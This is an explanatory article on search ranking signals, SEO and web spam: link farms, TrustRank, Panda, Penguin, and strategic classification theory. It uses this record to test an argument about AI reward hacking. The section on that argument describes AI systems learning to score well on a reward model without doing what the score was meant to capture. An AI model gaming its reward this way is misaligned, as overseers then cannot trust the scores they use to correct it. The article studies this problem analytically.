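# Search ranking and search engine optimization: can a proxy under attack be kept on target by constant correction?

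## What ranking signals measure and how they are gamed

A web search engine answers a query with an ordered list of pages. A higher place brings a page's owner more visitors, and with them more sales or advertising income. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of changing a site, or the links that lead to it, so that it ranks higher. Some of this work makes pages more useful, but some only inflates the measurements the engine uses to rank them. Engineers at Google and rival companies have been revising those measurements since the late 1990s as site owners learned to exploit them. Operators of email spam filters and payment fraud detectors have faced similar contests.

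The open question in all these fields is whether constant correction can keep a measurement useful while people work to exploit it, and how much effort that takes. The question also comes up in debates about AI risk, because developers train AI systems to score well on measurements that stand in for what the developers want.

### Why an engine has to score proxies

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, runs pharmacies. Someone who searches for "Kaiser pharmacy" may want to check a pharmacy's opening hours, renew a prescription, or find a job there. In 2005, *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, reported that one major search engine's second result for this query was a page from a site that repeated a few lines of dictionary definitions across thousands of pages, which linked to dozens of others.

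The search engine designer's target is a page that the person searching will find relevant and useful. Nobody can observe whether a page meets that target before the person has read it, and often nobody can afterwards. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company that every user comes with an intent "which you can only hope to guess" (quoted in Search Engine Land, *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*). There are also too many pages for people to read one by one. Google's index held perhaps 400 billion documents in 2020. For a common query, the engine first retrieves some tens of thousands of them, then scores several hundred more closely and shows about ten, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's 2024 ruling that Google had broken antitrust law.

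The engine ranks pages by a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the target. The simplest proxy for relevance is word overlap. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give the standard formula, which multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity in the whole collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its share is 0.2. If 4 of the 40 pages in the collection contain the word, its rarity is 40/4, or 10, and the page scores 2. If the page's owner then adds the word another 30 times, its share rises to 36/60, or 0.6, and the score triples to 6, though a reader learns nothing new.

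### How Google builds its score

Google combines many such measurements, called ranking signals. The fullest public account of how it does so comes from two exhibits in the antitrust case, which are notes of calls between Google engineers and the company's expert witness, the computer scientist James Allan. The notes are partly redacted, and the engineers had a reason to emphasize how much work the signals had taken, because Google was then fighting an order to share its data. But the notes' description of the general structure matches the court's findings.

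Google uses more than 100 raw signals, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Engineers combine raw signals into a smaller number of top-level signals, and the top-level signals produce one final score for each page. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, the judge compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of sub-signals beneath it. Nayak described the arithmetic as a linear combination of logarithms:

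top-level signal = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃ + …

Here each x is a raw signal, such as a count of links, and each w is the weight that Google gives it. The logarithm damps large numbers. If a count of links enters this way, going from 10 links to 100 adds as much to the score as going from 100 to 1,000, so a spammer needs ten times as many new links for each equal gain. Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, so a higher value always pushes the ranking in the same direction. Inflating a favorable signal therefore cannot hurt a site's ranking unless another signal penalizes the excess.

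Hyung-Jin Kim, who worked on several of the main signals, described the lower layers of Google's ranking system in the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). The fundamental signals are anchors (the links that point to a page), body (the words on it) and clicks (how long users historically stayed there before returning to the results). Google combines them to estimate topicality, or how well a page matches the query. A separate page quality score, Q*, estimates trustworthiness. It depends mostly on the site and varies little between queries. PageRank, Google's early measure that counts links and gives more weight to those from important pages, is now one of its inputs. Engineers build most signals by hand so that they can find the fault when something breaks. They fit curves to page data, clicks and human judges' labels, and choose the thresholds.

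Navboost is a record of which results users clicked for each query over the most recent 13 months, split by location and device type. Google also uses neural ranking models, which are trained networks that score how well a page answers a query, but the court found that they had not replaced Navboost. The table lists the main signals and how people inflate them.

| Signal | What Google measures | What it stands in for | Ways to inflate it |
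|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Words on the page | The page's subject | Repeated keywords; white text on a white background |
| Anchors | Links from other pages | Other people's judgment of the page | Bought links; forum comments; link farms (groups of pages made to link to one target) |
| Clicks, including Navboost | Which results users choose, and for how long | Searchers' satisfaction | Click-bait titles; false clicks |
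| Page quality (Q*) | Trustworthiness, mostly of the whole site | A reliable source | Buying a defunct charity's domain; renting space on a respected site |

Clicks are a valuable ranking signal but an unsafe one. The court called queries and clicks "a strong proxy for users' intent". An internal Google presentation said that showing users what they want to click is close to the company's goal, but warned that relying on clicks alone would promote click-bait and pornography. Nayak told Allan that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to a better user experience.

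### Where optimization becomes spam

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define web spamming as any deliberate action meant to win a page an unjustifiably favorable score, "considering the page's true value". They add that this definition makes most professional optimizers spammers, since much of their work raises a page's score without changing its value. Some optimizers counted as spam only attempts to rank for queries unrelated to a page's topic. The academic definition is clear enough in principle, but it depends on a page's true value, which a search engine cannot measure.

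Google's current spam policies define spam by its purpose instead. They forbid techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems, and many of the specific rules depend on words like "primarily" and "mainly". A paid link is spam unless the site owner tags it to be ignored for ranking. Text may stay hidden until the reader opens a menu, but it may not be hidden from people while search engines can still read it. A newspaper may run a coupon section with an outside partner if its own staff are involved enough. Google's reviewers judge that involvement from layout, authorship, quality and duplication, and no single factor is decisive.

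Google now defines spam as techniques rather than web content, according to Search Engine Roundtable, and in May 2026 it extended its spam rules to attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers, according to Gizmodo. Whether a page is penalized can also depend on where the searcher is. Google prohibits placing third-party pages on an established site to exploit that site's reputation, and it enforces the rule through manual actions, which are penalties that a human reviewer applies to a particular site. After the European Commission opened an investigation, Google stopped applying this penalty to results shown to users in the European Economic Area from 30 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026).

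Google has also encouraged optimization when it helped searchers. As phones spread, Google told site developers that it would rank mobile-friendly sites highly in searches from phones, and gave them a tool for shortening loading times. Owners who responded wanted a higher rank, but their changes also helped readers with phones. Whether optimization harms a proxy depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score also serves the reader.

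### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. The paper does not cover search, but there are examples of all four in search.

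**Regressional.** If the proxy M equals the target G plus random noise, selecting pages with a high M selects for high noise as well as high G. Among thousands of pages on a subject, the one with the most links is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. For example, it appeared early, or a popular site happened to mention it. If quality and luck follow bell curves of equal width, a page that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It reduces the benefit of selection, but by itself it does not mean that a page with a higher score is likely to be worse.

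**Extremal.** A relationship that holds over the ordinary range may break down at extreme values. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes a standard method that treats the query and each document as lists of word counts and returns the document closest to the query. It worked on controlled collections of news stories and scientific papers. On the web, a major engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". On plain word counts, a page of those three words has a closeness of 0.82 out of 1, while a biography that uses each name ten times, along with 500 other words once each, reaches only 0.53. The short page can therefore outrank the biography even if nobody designed it to.

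In the **causal** case, the designer's own action breaks the link between proxy and target. An early Google signal compared how often users clicked a result with how often the engine had shown it. Users click more on the first result, so for the query "currency conversion", a reasonable page in first place could collect more clicks than an equally good or better page in second. A ranking based on those clicks would then keep the first page on top. A Google engineer fixed the signal by adjusting for each link's position.

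An **adversarial** failure occurs when someone with other goals exploits the proxy. Google had judged a page's quality partly by how many other documents linked to it. Content farms, large sites full of cheap articles, appeared to draw search traffic and show advertisements. Kim started Google's page quality team about 2008, around the time the problem emerged. He recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a cobra effect, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

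Luck, near-empty pages and position bias would cause ranking errors even if no site owner cared about rank. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that opponents can work through the same mechanisms, by pushing pages into the extreme range or by changing what causes a high score. But opponents look for errors on purpose, and they look again after a repair. Once an engineer has corrected click counts for position, nobody is working to bring the bias back, whereas the owner of a content farm that has lost its traffic has a strong reason to try something else.

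Manipulation and a shortage of suitable pages can look the same from the search engine's side. Google once received reports that a Holocaust denier's page ranked first for the query "did the Holocaust occur". Deliberate link building could produce that result, but so could a lack of reputable pages that phrase the matter as a question. The two causes would need different lasting fixes.

### The correction loop

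Spammers repeatedly find ways to exploit Google's ranking signals, and Google detects and repairs each exploit before they find a new one. This correction loop needs a signal, people who profit from inflating it, a check on quality that is separate from the signal, and a means of repair. The separate check matters most, because engineers who judged results only by the inflated score would mistake spam for good results.

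Google checks its results mainly with human raters. About 16,000 of them around the world judge results against published guidelines, from the standpoint of a typical user, and Google turns their judgments into an Information Satisfaction (IS) score. In an example Nayak gave, raters judge the current results for a sample of 15,000 queries, engineers try a change to the ranking, and raters then judge only the new results. To give a sense of scale, he said that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. In other tests, a rater compares results from the current and proposed systems side by side. The ratings do not directly change any page's rank, as Google explains in its account of the guidelines, so a page's owner gains nothing immediately by pleasing a rater.

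According to internal Google documents from 2018 and 2021, raters may not understand technical queries, cannot accurately judge how popular something is, and undervalue fresh results. Google supplements their ratings with live experiments, in which it tries a changed ranking on real users and counts the clicks that lead to a long visit, weighted by position. Its third source of feedback is complaints from the press, site owners, and users who file spam reports. Kim said that people complain most about page quality.

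Rater judgments and live experiments are not wholly independent of the score. Google uses rater judgments to fit its hand-built signals and fine-tune its neural models, so the ranking partly reflects what raters like, including their mistakes. Live experiments rely on clicks, which are also an input to Navboost. A misleading page could pass both tests if it looked trustworthy to a hurried rater and held visitors for a few minutes. Complaints don't have this problem, but they arrive late and cover only faults that somebody has noticed.

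When a check finds a fault, Google can penalize a single site through a manual action or change its signals and their weights for all sites, which is a ranking update. It also retires signals, sometimes because they have become less effective as the internet evolves, according to Nayak. The internal presentation on clicks included repair in the plan from the start, recommending that Google predict what users will click, boost those results and then patch the quality and relevance problems that followed. It noted that Google had done this for years.

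### The argument under test

That record has suggested a reassuring argument about AI. Developers often train AI systems against a reward model, a trained model whose score stands in for human judgment, and a system can learn to score well without doing what the score was meant to capture, a failure called reward hacking. The argument that developers can manage this has three premises:

1. A proxy under optimization fails only if the optimization outruns the correction.
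2. Search and email spam filtering show that correction can keep pace, over decades and against people with money at stake.
3. AI developers can correct their proxies in the same way.

The first premise is about how proxies fail, and models of the contest can test it. The second is historical. "Keeping pace" requires that results stay about as relevant as before, without placing more of a burden on searchers, honest site owners and the company than they can bear. Google's survival as a business is not enough. The third premise depends on matching the parts of the correction loop in search to those in AI training. The reward model corresponds to the ranking signal, the AI system in training to the site owner, human evaluation to the separate check, and retraining to the repair.

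## The case record: signals attacked and revised from 1998 to 2026

The claim that search engines have kept pace with spammers rests first on history. Between 1998 and 2026, spammers learned to exploit word counts, then links, then weaknesses in Google's measures of page quality, and engineers responded each time with new or altered signals. Such cases can show that repair is possible, but none of the repairs described below was final.

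The cases are weaker evidence about the overall quality of results. They include only exploits that somebody noticed, often because users complained or Google announced a fix, so they omit spam that fooled engineers, raters and searchers. Google also wrote most of the accounts of its own repairs.

### From word counts to links

Early engines ranked a page by how often and how prominently it used the words of the query. Leskovec and Ghashami (2023), in *CS246*, the slides for a Stanford data mining course, describe how a shirt seller could exploit this to attract people searching for movies. The seller could add the word "movie" to the page 1,000 times, in the same color as the background. Alternatively, the seller could search for "movie", copy the text of the top result and hide it on the page. Copying works even if the seller doesn't know how the engine scores pages.

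By 1998, according to Brin and Page, many companies specialized in manipulating search engines for profit. Metadata, the descriptions that page owners supply for machines, had largely failed as a signal because they abused any text that readers could not see. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own page in the top ten results for its name.

Google responded by relying on what other people wrote about a page. It credited the words in a link to the page that the link pointed to, and it used PageRank to estimate how important each page was. The shirt seller could still write "movie" on a page, but few other sites would link to it as a movie page, so the seller next built sites to supply those links.

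### PageRank and the link farm

Brin and Page explained PageRank with an imaginary surfer who keeps clicking on links at random and sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

p(i) = c × Σ p(j)/out(j) + (1 − c)/N

The sum covers every page j that links to page i, and out(j) is the number of links on page j. N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor c, usually 0.85, is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. Every page receives a base score of (1 − c)/N, usually 0.15/N, even if no page links to it. A link farm collects these base scores.

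Suppose a spammer owns a target page and k farm pages. Each farm page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Links from outside the farm, such as links in blog comments, bring the target an additional score of x. Let t be the target's PageRank and f the PageRank of each farm page. Each farm page gets an equal share of what the target passes on, plus the base score:

f = ct/k + (1 − c)/N

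The target gets x, the scores that the k farm pages pass to it, and its own base score:

t = x + ckf + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = x + c²t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

and solving for t gives

t = x/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85, this is about 3.6x + 0.46k/N, plus a negligible 0.54/N.

The factor of 3.6 comes from the loop between the target and the farm. The target passes 0.85 of each unit of score it receives to the farm pages, and they pass 0.85 of that back, so about 0.72 returns on each round trip. The series 1 + 0.72 + 0.52 + … adds up to 3.6. The factor is the same for a farm of any size, even a single page.

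The other term depends on the number of farm pages. PageRank scores across the web add up to at most one, so the average page scores at most 1/N. A farm of 1,000 pages gives its target about 460/N, at least 460 times the average, with no outside links. That would not rank a shirt seller above a leading movie site, but Leskovec and Ghashami describe farms with millions of pages.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They also showed that spammers gain by cooperating. If two spammers with farms of equal size link their targets to each other and drop the links back to the farm pages, each target's gain rises from 0.46k/N to 0.85k/N. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina were confident that publishing this would not help spammers, who already used all the techniques widely.

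### TrustRank's trusted starting pages

One way to counter link farms is to search for their characteristic shape, a page that exchanges links with a very large number of others. Leskovec and Ghashami warn that this leads to a further contest over hiding and detecting farms. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) instead proposes removing the farm's source of score. TrustRank keeps the PageRank formula, but the bored surfer jumps only to a set of trusted pages, called seeds, chosen by people.

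Farm pages are not seeds, so their base score falls from 0.15/N to zero. The farm's equations become f = ct/k and t = x + c²t, where x is now the trust that arrives through outside links. The solution is t = x/(1 − c²), or 3.6x. The 0.46k/N term disappears, so a farm of a million pages raises its target's score no more than a farm of one page. Brin and Page had already written in 1998 that restricting the jump to chosen pages could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

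The multiplier of 3.6 still applies, however, so outside links become the spammer's best remaining opportunity. TrustRank depends on good pages seldom linking to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues already knew of two ways to get links from good pages. Spammers posted links on unmoderated message boards, and they built "honey pots", pages that offered something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but also contained hidden links to spam. Other site owners linked to the useful material and unknowingly passed on their trust.

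By a rough calculation, one link from a seed could gain a spammer as much as a farm of about 1,700 sites would under ordinary PageRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues used 178 seeds for about 31 million sites, so each seed had a base score of 0.15/178. If a seed links to 100 sites, including a spammer's, that link adds at least 0.85 × 0.15/17,800, or about 7 millionths, to the spammer's score, and the loop raises this to 26 millionths. The seeds therefore had to be sites that spammers could not write on. Gyöngyi and colleagues accepted only sites where an identifiable authority, such as a university, government body or company, controlled the contents.

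To choose them, the researchers first used an algorithm to rank sites by how much of the web a surfer could reach from each one. The top of the list was full of spam because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large hand-edited catalog of websites, and so had pages that linked to sites across the web. The researchers discarded sites that no major web directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178.

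Researchers tested TrustRank on the sites that AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They sorted the sites by PageRank, divided the list into 20 groups with equal shares of the total PageRank, and drew 50 sites from each. One of the researchers then spent weeks judging which were spam. Spam made up almost 20 percent of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group and half of those in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers ranked the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

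The result is good evidence that TrustRank could clean up the web of 2003. It is weaker evidence of how long the improvement would have lasted, because nobody who built those sites had yet had a reason to seek trust from seeds. The method can also disadvantage honest sites, because a good page gets no trust if no chain of links leads to it from a seed. More than a third of the sites had no incoming links. *Topical TrustRank*, a later paper, found that the seeds may not represent the web's range of topics and that the method favors larger communities of sites.

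The same test provides rare data on spam that a search engine had failed to remove. Of the 748 sites that could be classified, 135 (18 percent) were spam, even though search companies already employed specialists to find it. A public list of exploits and repairs would not have revealed that figure.

Google appears to have adopted a similar idea. In a 2025 call with Google's expert witness, Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim described PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source", according to notes of the call that the US Department of Justice published as a trial exhibit. The notes do not record when Google made the change or whether TrustRank inspired it.

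### Nofollow and Penguin

Blog comments were an easy source of outside links because anyone could leave one on a respected site. Google announced in *Preventing comment spam* (2005) that links tagged "nofollow" would earn no credit in its rankings. In the farm equation, a tagged comment link contributes zero to x. Yahoo and MSN backed the tag at the same time, and several makers of blog software agreed to take part, according to The Signpost's *Wikipedia ponders joining search engines in fight against spam* (2005).

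Bloggers disagreed about whether nofollow would work. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, hoped that it could reduce comment spam if the main software makers adopted it. He also passed on the blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would still post everywhere in the hope of reaching an undefended site. Fourteen years later Google turned off comments on its own blog, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) observed that the tag had not saved even that blog's comments. The tag could protect Google's link signal without protecting bloggers from spam, because posting another comment takes so little effort that spammers have little reason to check first whether the link will count.

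Nofollow also did nothing about links that site owners sold or traded. In April 2012 Google launched the Penguin update, which lowered the rankings of sites that Google believed were breaking its rules against keyword stuffing and link schemes like these. Google's announcement, *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), described a site with unrelated links placed in text that software had reworded until it was unreadable. The update noticeably changed the results for about 3.1 percent of English queries. The share was higher for Polish queries, about 5 percent, because Polish results contained more spam. Google did not disclose the signals it had used, so that spammers could not game them.

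The announcement also included a picture of a page stuffed with keywords, 14 years after Brin and Page had written about hidden text. Links had made keyword stuffing less rewarding, but spammers still tried it alongside newer exploits, and Google still had to guard against it.

### Content farms and Panda

Content farms posed a different problem because their articles were real text written by people. The articles matched popular queries and drew links, so they scored well on both signals while offering readers little. *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) gave the example of eHow, a site that generated articles from popular searches. Google's Pandu Nayak recalled that engineers had to develop new signals for quality in response.

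The largest public result was Panda, which Google launched in the United States in February 2011, about three years after Kim started the page quality team. In *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), Google said it meant to demote sites that added little value for users, copied from other websites or were "just not very useful", and to raise sites with original reporting, research or analysis. The change noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries, almost four times the share of English queries that Penguin later affected.

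A week before the Panda update, Google released a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their own results. This gave Google an unusually independent check on Panda, because engineers had not used the blocking data to build it. When they compared the two, they found that Panda addressed 84 percent of the several dozen domains that users blocked most. That is fair evidence that Panda caught sites searchers disliked, but it doesn't show how Panda treated the sites they liked. The overlap would still have been 84 percent if Panda had also demoted half the good sites on the web, and owners of legitimate sites did complain of losses. The share of queries affected is similarly limited, because it measures how much the results changed, not whether they improved.

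### Mass-produced articles and the helpful content system

Panda made thin articles less profitable, but publishers could still study what people searched for and produce passable pages on every topic. In August 2022 Google introduced the helpful content system to demote sites whose articles seemed to be written mainly to attract search traffic. The system ran constantly in the background, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Publishes Guide To Current & Retired Ranking Systems*. In 2012, by contrast, Google was still refreshing parts of Panda's data in periodic batches, so a site's assessment could be out of date until the next batch.

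Language models then removed the need to pay writers even a content farm's rates. Fluent, on-topic prose had already been weak evidence that someone had put effort into a page, and it became weaker. In March 2024 Google merged the helpful content system into its main ranking systems and added a spam policy against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The policy applies whether people or software write the pages, so Google has to judge their purpose but doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote them. Google also announced policies on expired domains and on the abuse of established sites' reputations at the same time.

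A year later Kim said that people still complained about page quality and that AI was making it worse. His remark doesn't measure how much spam got through.

### What Google has retired

Google removes signals as well as adding them. According to the notes of Nayak's call with Google's expert witness, another exhibit that the US Department of Justice published, Google drops signals that perform poorly, signals that engineers have improved on, and signals whose efficacy "degrades" as the internet evolves. This gradual loss of efficacy resembles Goodhart's law, but it can come from ordinary changes in the web as well as from manipulation. The notes contain no example of a signal that Google dropped because spammers had made it ineffective.

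Google seems to remove signals routinely. Of the 50 search changes it listed for March 2012, four switched off or removed a signal or classifier. One was a classifier for link text, which engineers turned off because other methods worked better. Another was a news-ranking signal that no longer improved relevance. Google did not mention spam as a reason for any of the four.

Search Engine Land's *Google publishes document on more notable ranking systems* reported that by 2022 Google had also retired two of its major repairs, Panda and Penguin, or merged them into newer systems. PageRank has outlasted both. Google's guide to its ranking systems describes it as still part of the core, although it has "evolved a lot". Its survival is only partly a success for the original signal. The PageRank of 1998 gave every page a base score and was open to any spammer with enough pages. The signal Kim described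 in 2025 measures something else, and Google uses it as one input among many.

### Spam updates in 2025 and 2026

Google now releases many of its fixes as spam updates, which improve its automated spam detection across all sites. Rijo (2026) lists the dates of the most recent ones in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*.

| Spam update | Started | Finished | Duration |
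|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 27 days |
| March 2026 | 24 March | 25 March | 19.5 hours |
| June 2026 | 24 June | 26 June | about 2 days |
| August 2026 | 18 August | 21 August | about 3 days |
| September 2026 | 24 September | 8 October | 13 days, 16 hours |

Search Engine Roundtable's list, which Rijo used, contains 15 spam updates since June 2021, eleven in the four and a half years before 2026 and four in 2026. The faster pace could mean that spam was growing or that Google had become quicker at releasing fixes. The durations are also hard to interpret. Google called the September update "a normal spam update" but did not explain why it took two weeks instead of the one or two days that an employee's slides had given as usual.

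The published details do not establish that Google aimed these updates at mass-produced AI text, although the 2024 policy and Kim's remark suggest it. For the September update, Google did not disclose which kinds of site it was targeting or how many searches were affected. Outsiders can see which sites lost visitors but have to guess which rule those sites had broken.

Google also revises its rankings through core updates, which are broad changes not limited to spam. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* that one finished on 24 November 2026 after nearly 14 days. Templated site sections with many near-identical pages were among those that lost visibility. In *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, Taylor (2026) compared the update to Google's change against content farms 15 years earlier. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google preannounces December 2026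 core update* that Google announced a December update on the day the November one finished.

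## Theory: models of a contest between a scoring rule and those it scores

The case record shows that Google kept having to repair its signals, but not whether better engineering could have avoided this or whether the contest itself rules out a lasting repair. Researchers in computer science and economics have studied simplified contests in which each side's aims, knowledge and costs are explicit. Their theorems give exact conditions under which a scoring rule survives gaming, but only for contests that fit the assumptions.

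### Raising the bar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school admitted students on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

In the model, a designer publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Each person sees the rule and can then change their measured features, at a cost the designer also knows. People do this when acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The designer wants to accept those who deserved it before anyone changed their features.

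Suppose web pages have a true quality from 0 to 10, with equally many pages at each whole number, and pages of quality 5 or more should rank. The engine can measure only a score, which equals true quality plus any points the owner fakes. Each faked point costs the owner 1, ranking is worth 2, and an owner who would break even fakes the points.

| Cutoff | Lowest quality that ranks | Quality levels sorted wrongly | Average cost for a deserving page to rank |
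|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 5 | none | 0.50 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 1.00 |

With a cutoff of 5, the owner of a quality 3 page buys two fake points and ranks. A cutoff of 7 keeps out even the quality 4 page, which would need three points, and sorts every page correctly. But the owners of quality 5 and quality 6 pages then have to buy fake points to rank. Total spending on faking is the same at both cutoffs, but raising the cutoff to 7 shifts it from the owners of undeserving pages to the owners of deserving ones.

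Hardt and colleagues proved that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule from labeled examples if the effort needed to change features follows a "separable" cost function. In the simplest case, each set of features takes a certain amount of effort to reach, and moving from one set to another takes the difference. If these amounts add up across features, the designer can weight each feature by how hard it is to fake and use the examples only to choose the cutoff. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a page on a social network. The number of likes may predict how good the page is, but a robust rule gives likes little weight because they are easy to fake.

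Without such a cost structure, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum, a more modest goal, is hard under a similar assumption from complexity theory. Engineers therefore can't generally expect to calculate a robust rule in advance, though approximate rules may still help. In a test on review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the researchers' estimate of the costs was well off.

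In the same example, faking can become cheaper, as it did for fluent prose once language models could write it. If each faked point costs c, an owner can afford up to 2/c points, so the cutoff that sorts pages correctly is 5 + 2/c. At c = 0.1 the cutoff is 25, and even the owner of a page of quality 10 has to fake 15 points, at a cost of 1.5. As c approaches zero, the owner of every deserving page spends almost the full value of ranking on faking, although the engine still sorts perfectly. If faking is free, no cutoff works. Accurate results therefore don't prove that correction has kept pace at a bearable cost.

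### The burden on those who deserve to pass

Milli and colleagues call the average cost to a deserving person of gaining acceptance the "social burden". They proved that the tradeoff in the table holds generally, provided that looking more deserving costs more the larger the change, and looking less deserving costs nothing. Under those assumptions, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best rule for a world without gaming imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule under gaming, which Hardt and colleagues look for, imposes the highest burden of all the reasonable choices. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers should often choose a rule between these two, such as the cutoff of 6.

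The burden can also be unequal. If a small publisher has to pay 1.5 for each faked point, raising a page of quality 5 to a cutoff of 7 costs 3, so the publisher gives up and a deserving page disappears. Milli and colleagues proved that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the burden, and that the gap widens as the institution makes its rule more accurate. They illustrated this with American credit score data.

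### A filter designed to expect disguise

Email filtering fits a slightly different model, in which only the spammers change their behavior. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, studied a naive Bayes filter. The filter adds up the evidence from a message's features, such as its words, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes those changes only if they cost less than delivery is worth.

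Suppose a message's score is just under 3 units above the threshold and delivery is worth 4 to the spammer. Removing the link to the spammer's shop would lower the score by 4 units but cost 5 in lost sales. Adding an innocent word lowers the score by 1 unit and costs 1. The spammer therefore adds three innocent words, at a cost of 3, and the message gets through.

The filter's designer can do the same calculation. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that accounts for the chance that an innocent-looking message is disguised spam, and in their experiments it did far better than an ordinary one. Honest senders don't alter their messages in this model, but they are harmed by false positives, since the filter may block a genuine message that resembles disguised spam.

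Spammers can then work out the best reply to the new filter, and the designer can reply again. This is the correction loop with part of the repair automated. Dalvi and colleagues mostly analyzed a single round. They proved that a stable outcome, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, exists when every disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general case open, so their work does not guarantee that the loop settles.

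They also assumed that the two sides know each other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic but also devised efficient ways for an attacker to reverse-engineer some simple filters. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions.

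### When chasing a score improves the thing scored

The models so far treat every response to the rule as waste. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) allows some responses to be useful. In its model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. These actions raise measured features, with constant or diminishing returns, and the evaluator sees only the features. The evaluator may use any rule under which better features never lead to a worse outcome.

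Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the evaluator can induce the intended effort if and only if the person cannot improve the features by shifting effort from intended actions to unintended ones. If any such rule works, so does a weighted sum of the features. Google's top-level signals, which are weighted sums of the logarithms of raw signals, have much the same form.

One of their examples is a review platform that ranks restaurants by ratings and number of visitors. Suppose $1,000 spent on better cooking adds 2 points to each measure, while the same amount spent on fake reviews adds 3 points to ratings alone, and spent on paid visitors adds 3 points to visits alone. If the platform counts only ratings, fake reviews raise a restaurant's score more than better cooking does, by 3 points to 2. If it adds the two measures together, better cooking raises the score more than either kind of faking,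 by 4 points to 3. Combining the signals works here, although each is easy to fake, because real improvement raises both at once.

But if faking becomes cheaper and $1,000 buys 5 points, no weights will make cooking the better choice. An owner with $2,000 can add 5 points to each measure by faking both, but only 4 to each by cooking. The platform then has to measure something new. This may be why Google sometimes had to develop new signals, as it did against content farms, instead of reweighting old ones.

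Site owners can respond usefully to a rule only if they know something about it, so a search engine has a reason to announce some of what it rewards. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people know the rule fully. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who know it only partly.

### When SEO improves results without improving pages

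Even SEO that does nothing for readers can sometimes improve a ranking, as Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, showed. They model two sites that compete for one unpaid link. Site i has the score

sᵢ = qᵢ + αeᵢ + εᵢ

Here q is the site's fixed quality and e is its SEO effort, which costs e²/2. The effectiveness of SEO is α, and the engine's measurement error is ε. A site that earns more from each visitor puts in more effort. If it is also the better site, its effort helps offset errors that would have ranked it second.

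Suppose one site is better by 1 point, the errors fall evenly between −1 and 1, and α is 1. Each visitor is worth 2 to one site and 1 to the other. Without SEO, the better site wins 87.5 percent of the time. With SEO, it wins 92 percent of the time if it earns more per visitor than the worse site, and 78 percent if it earns less.

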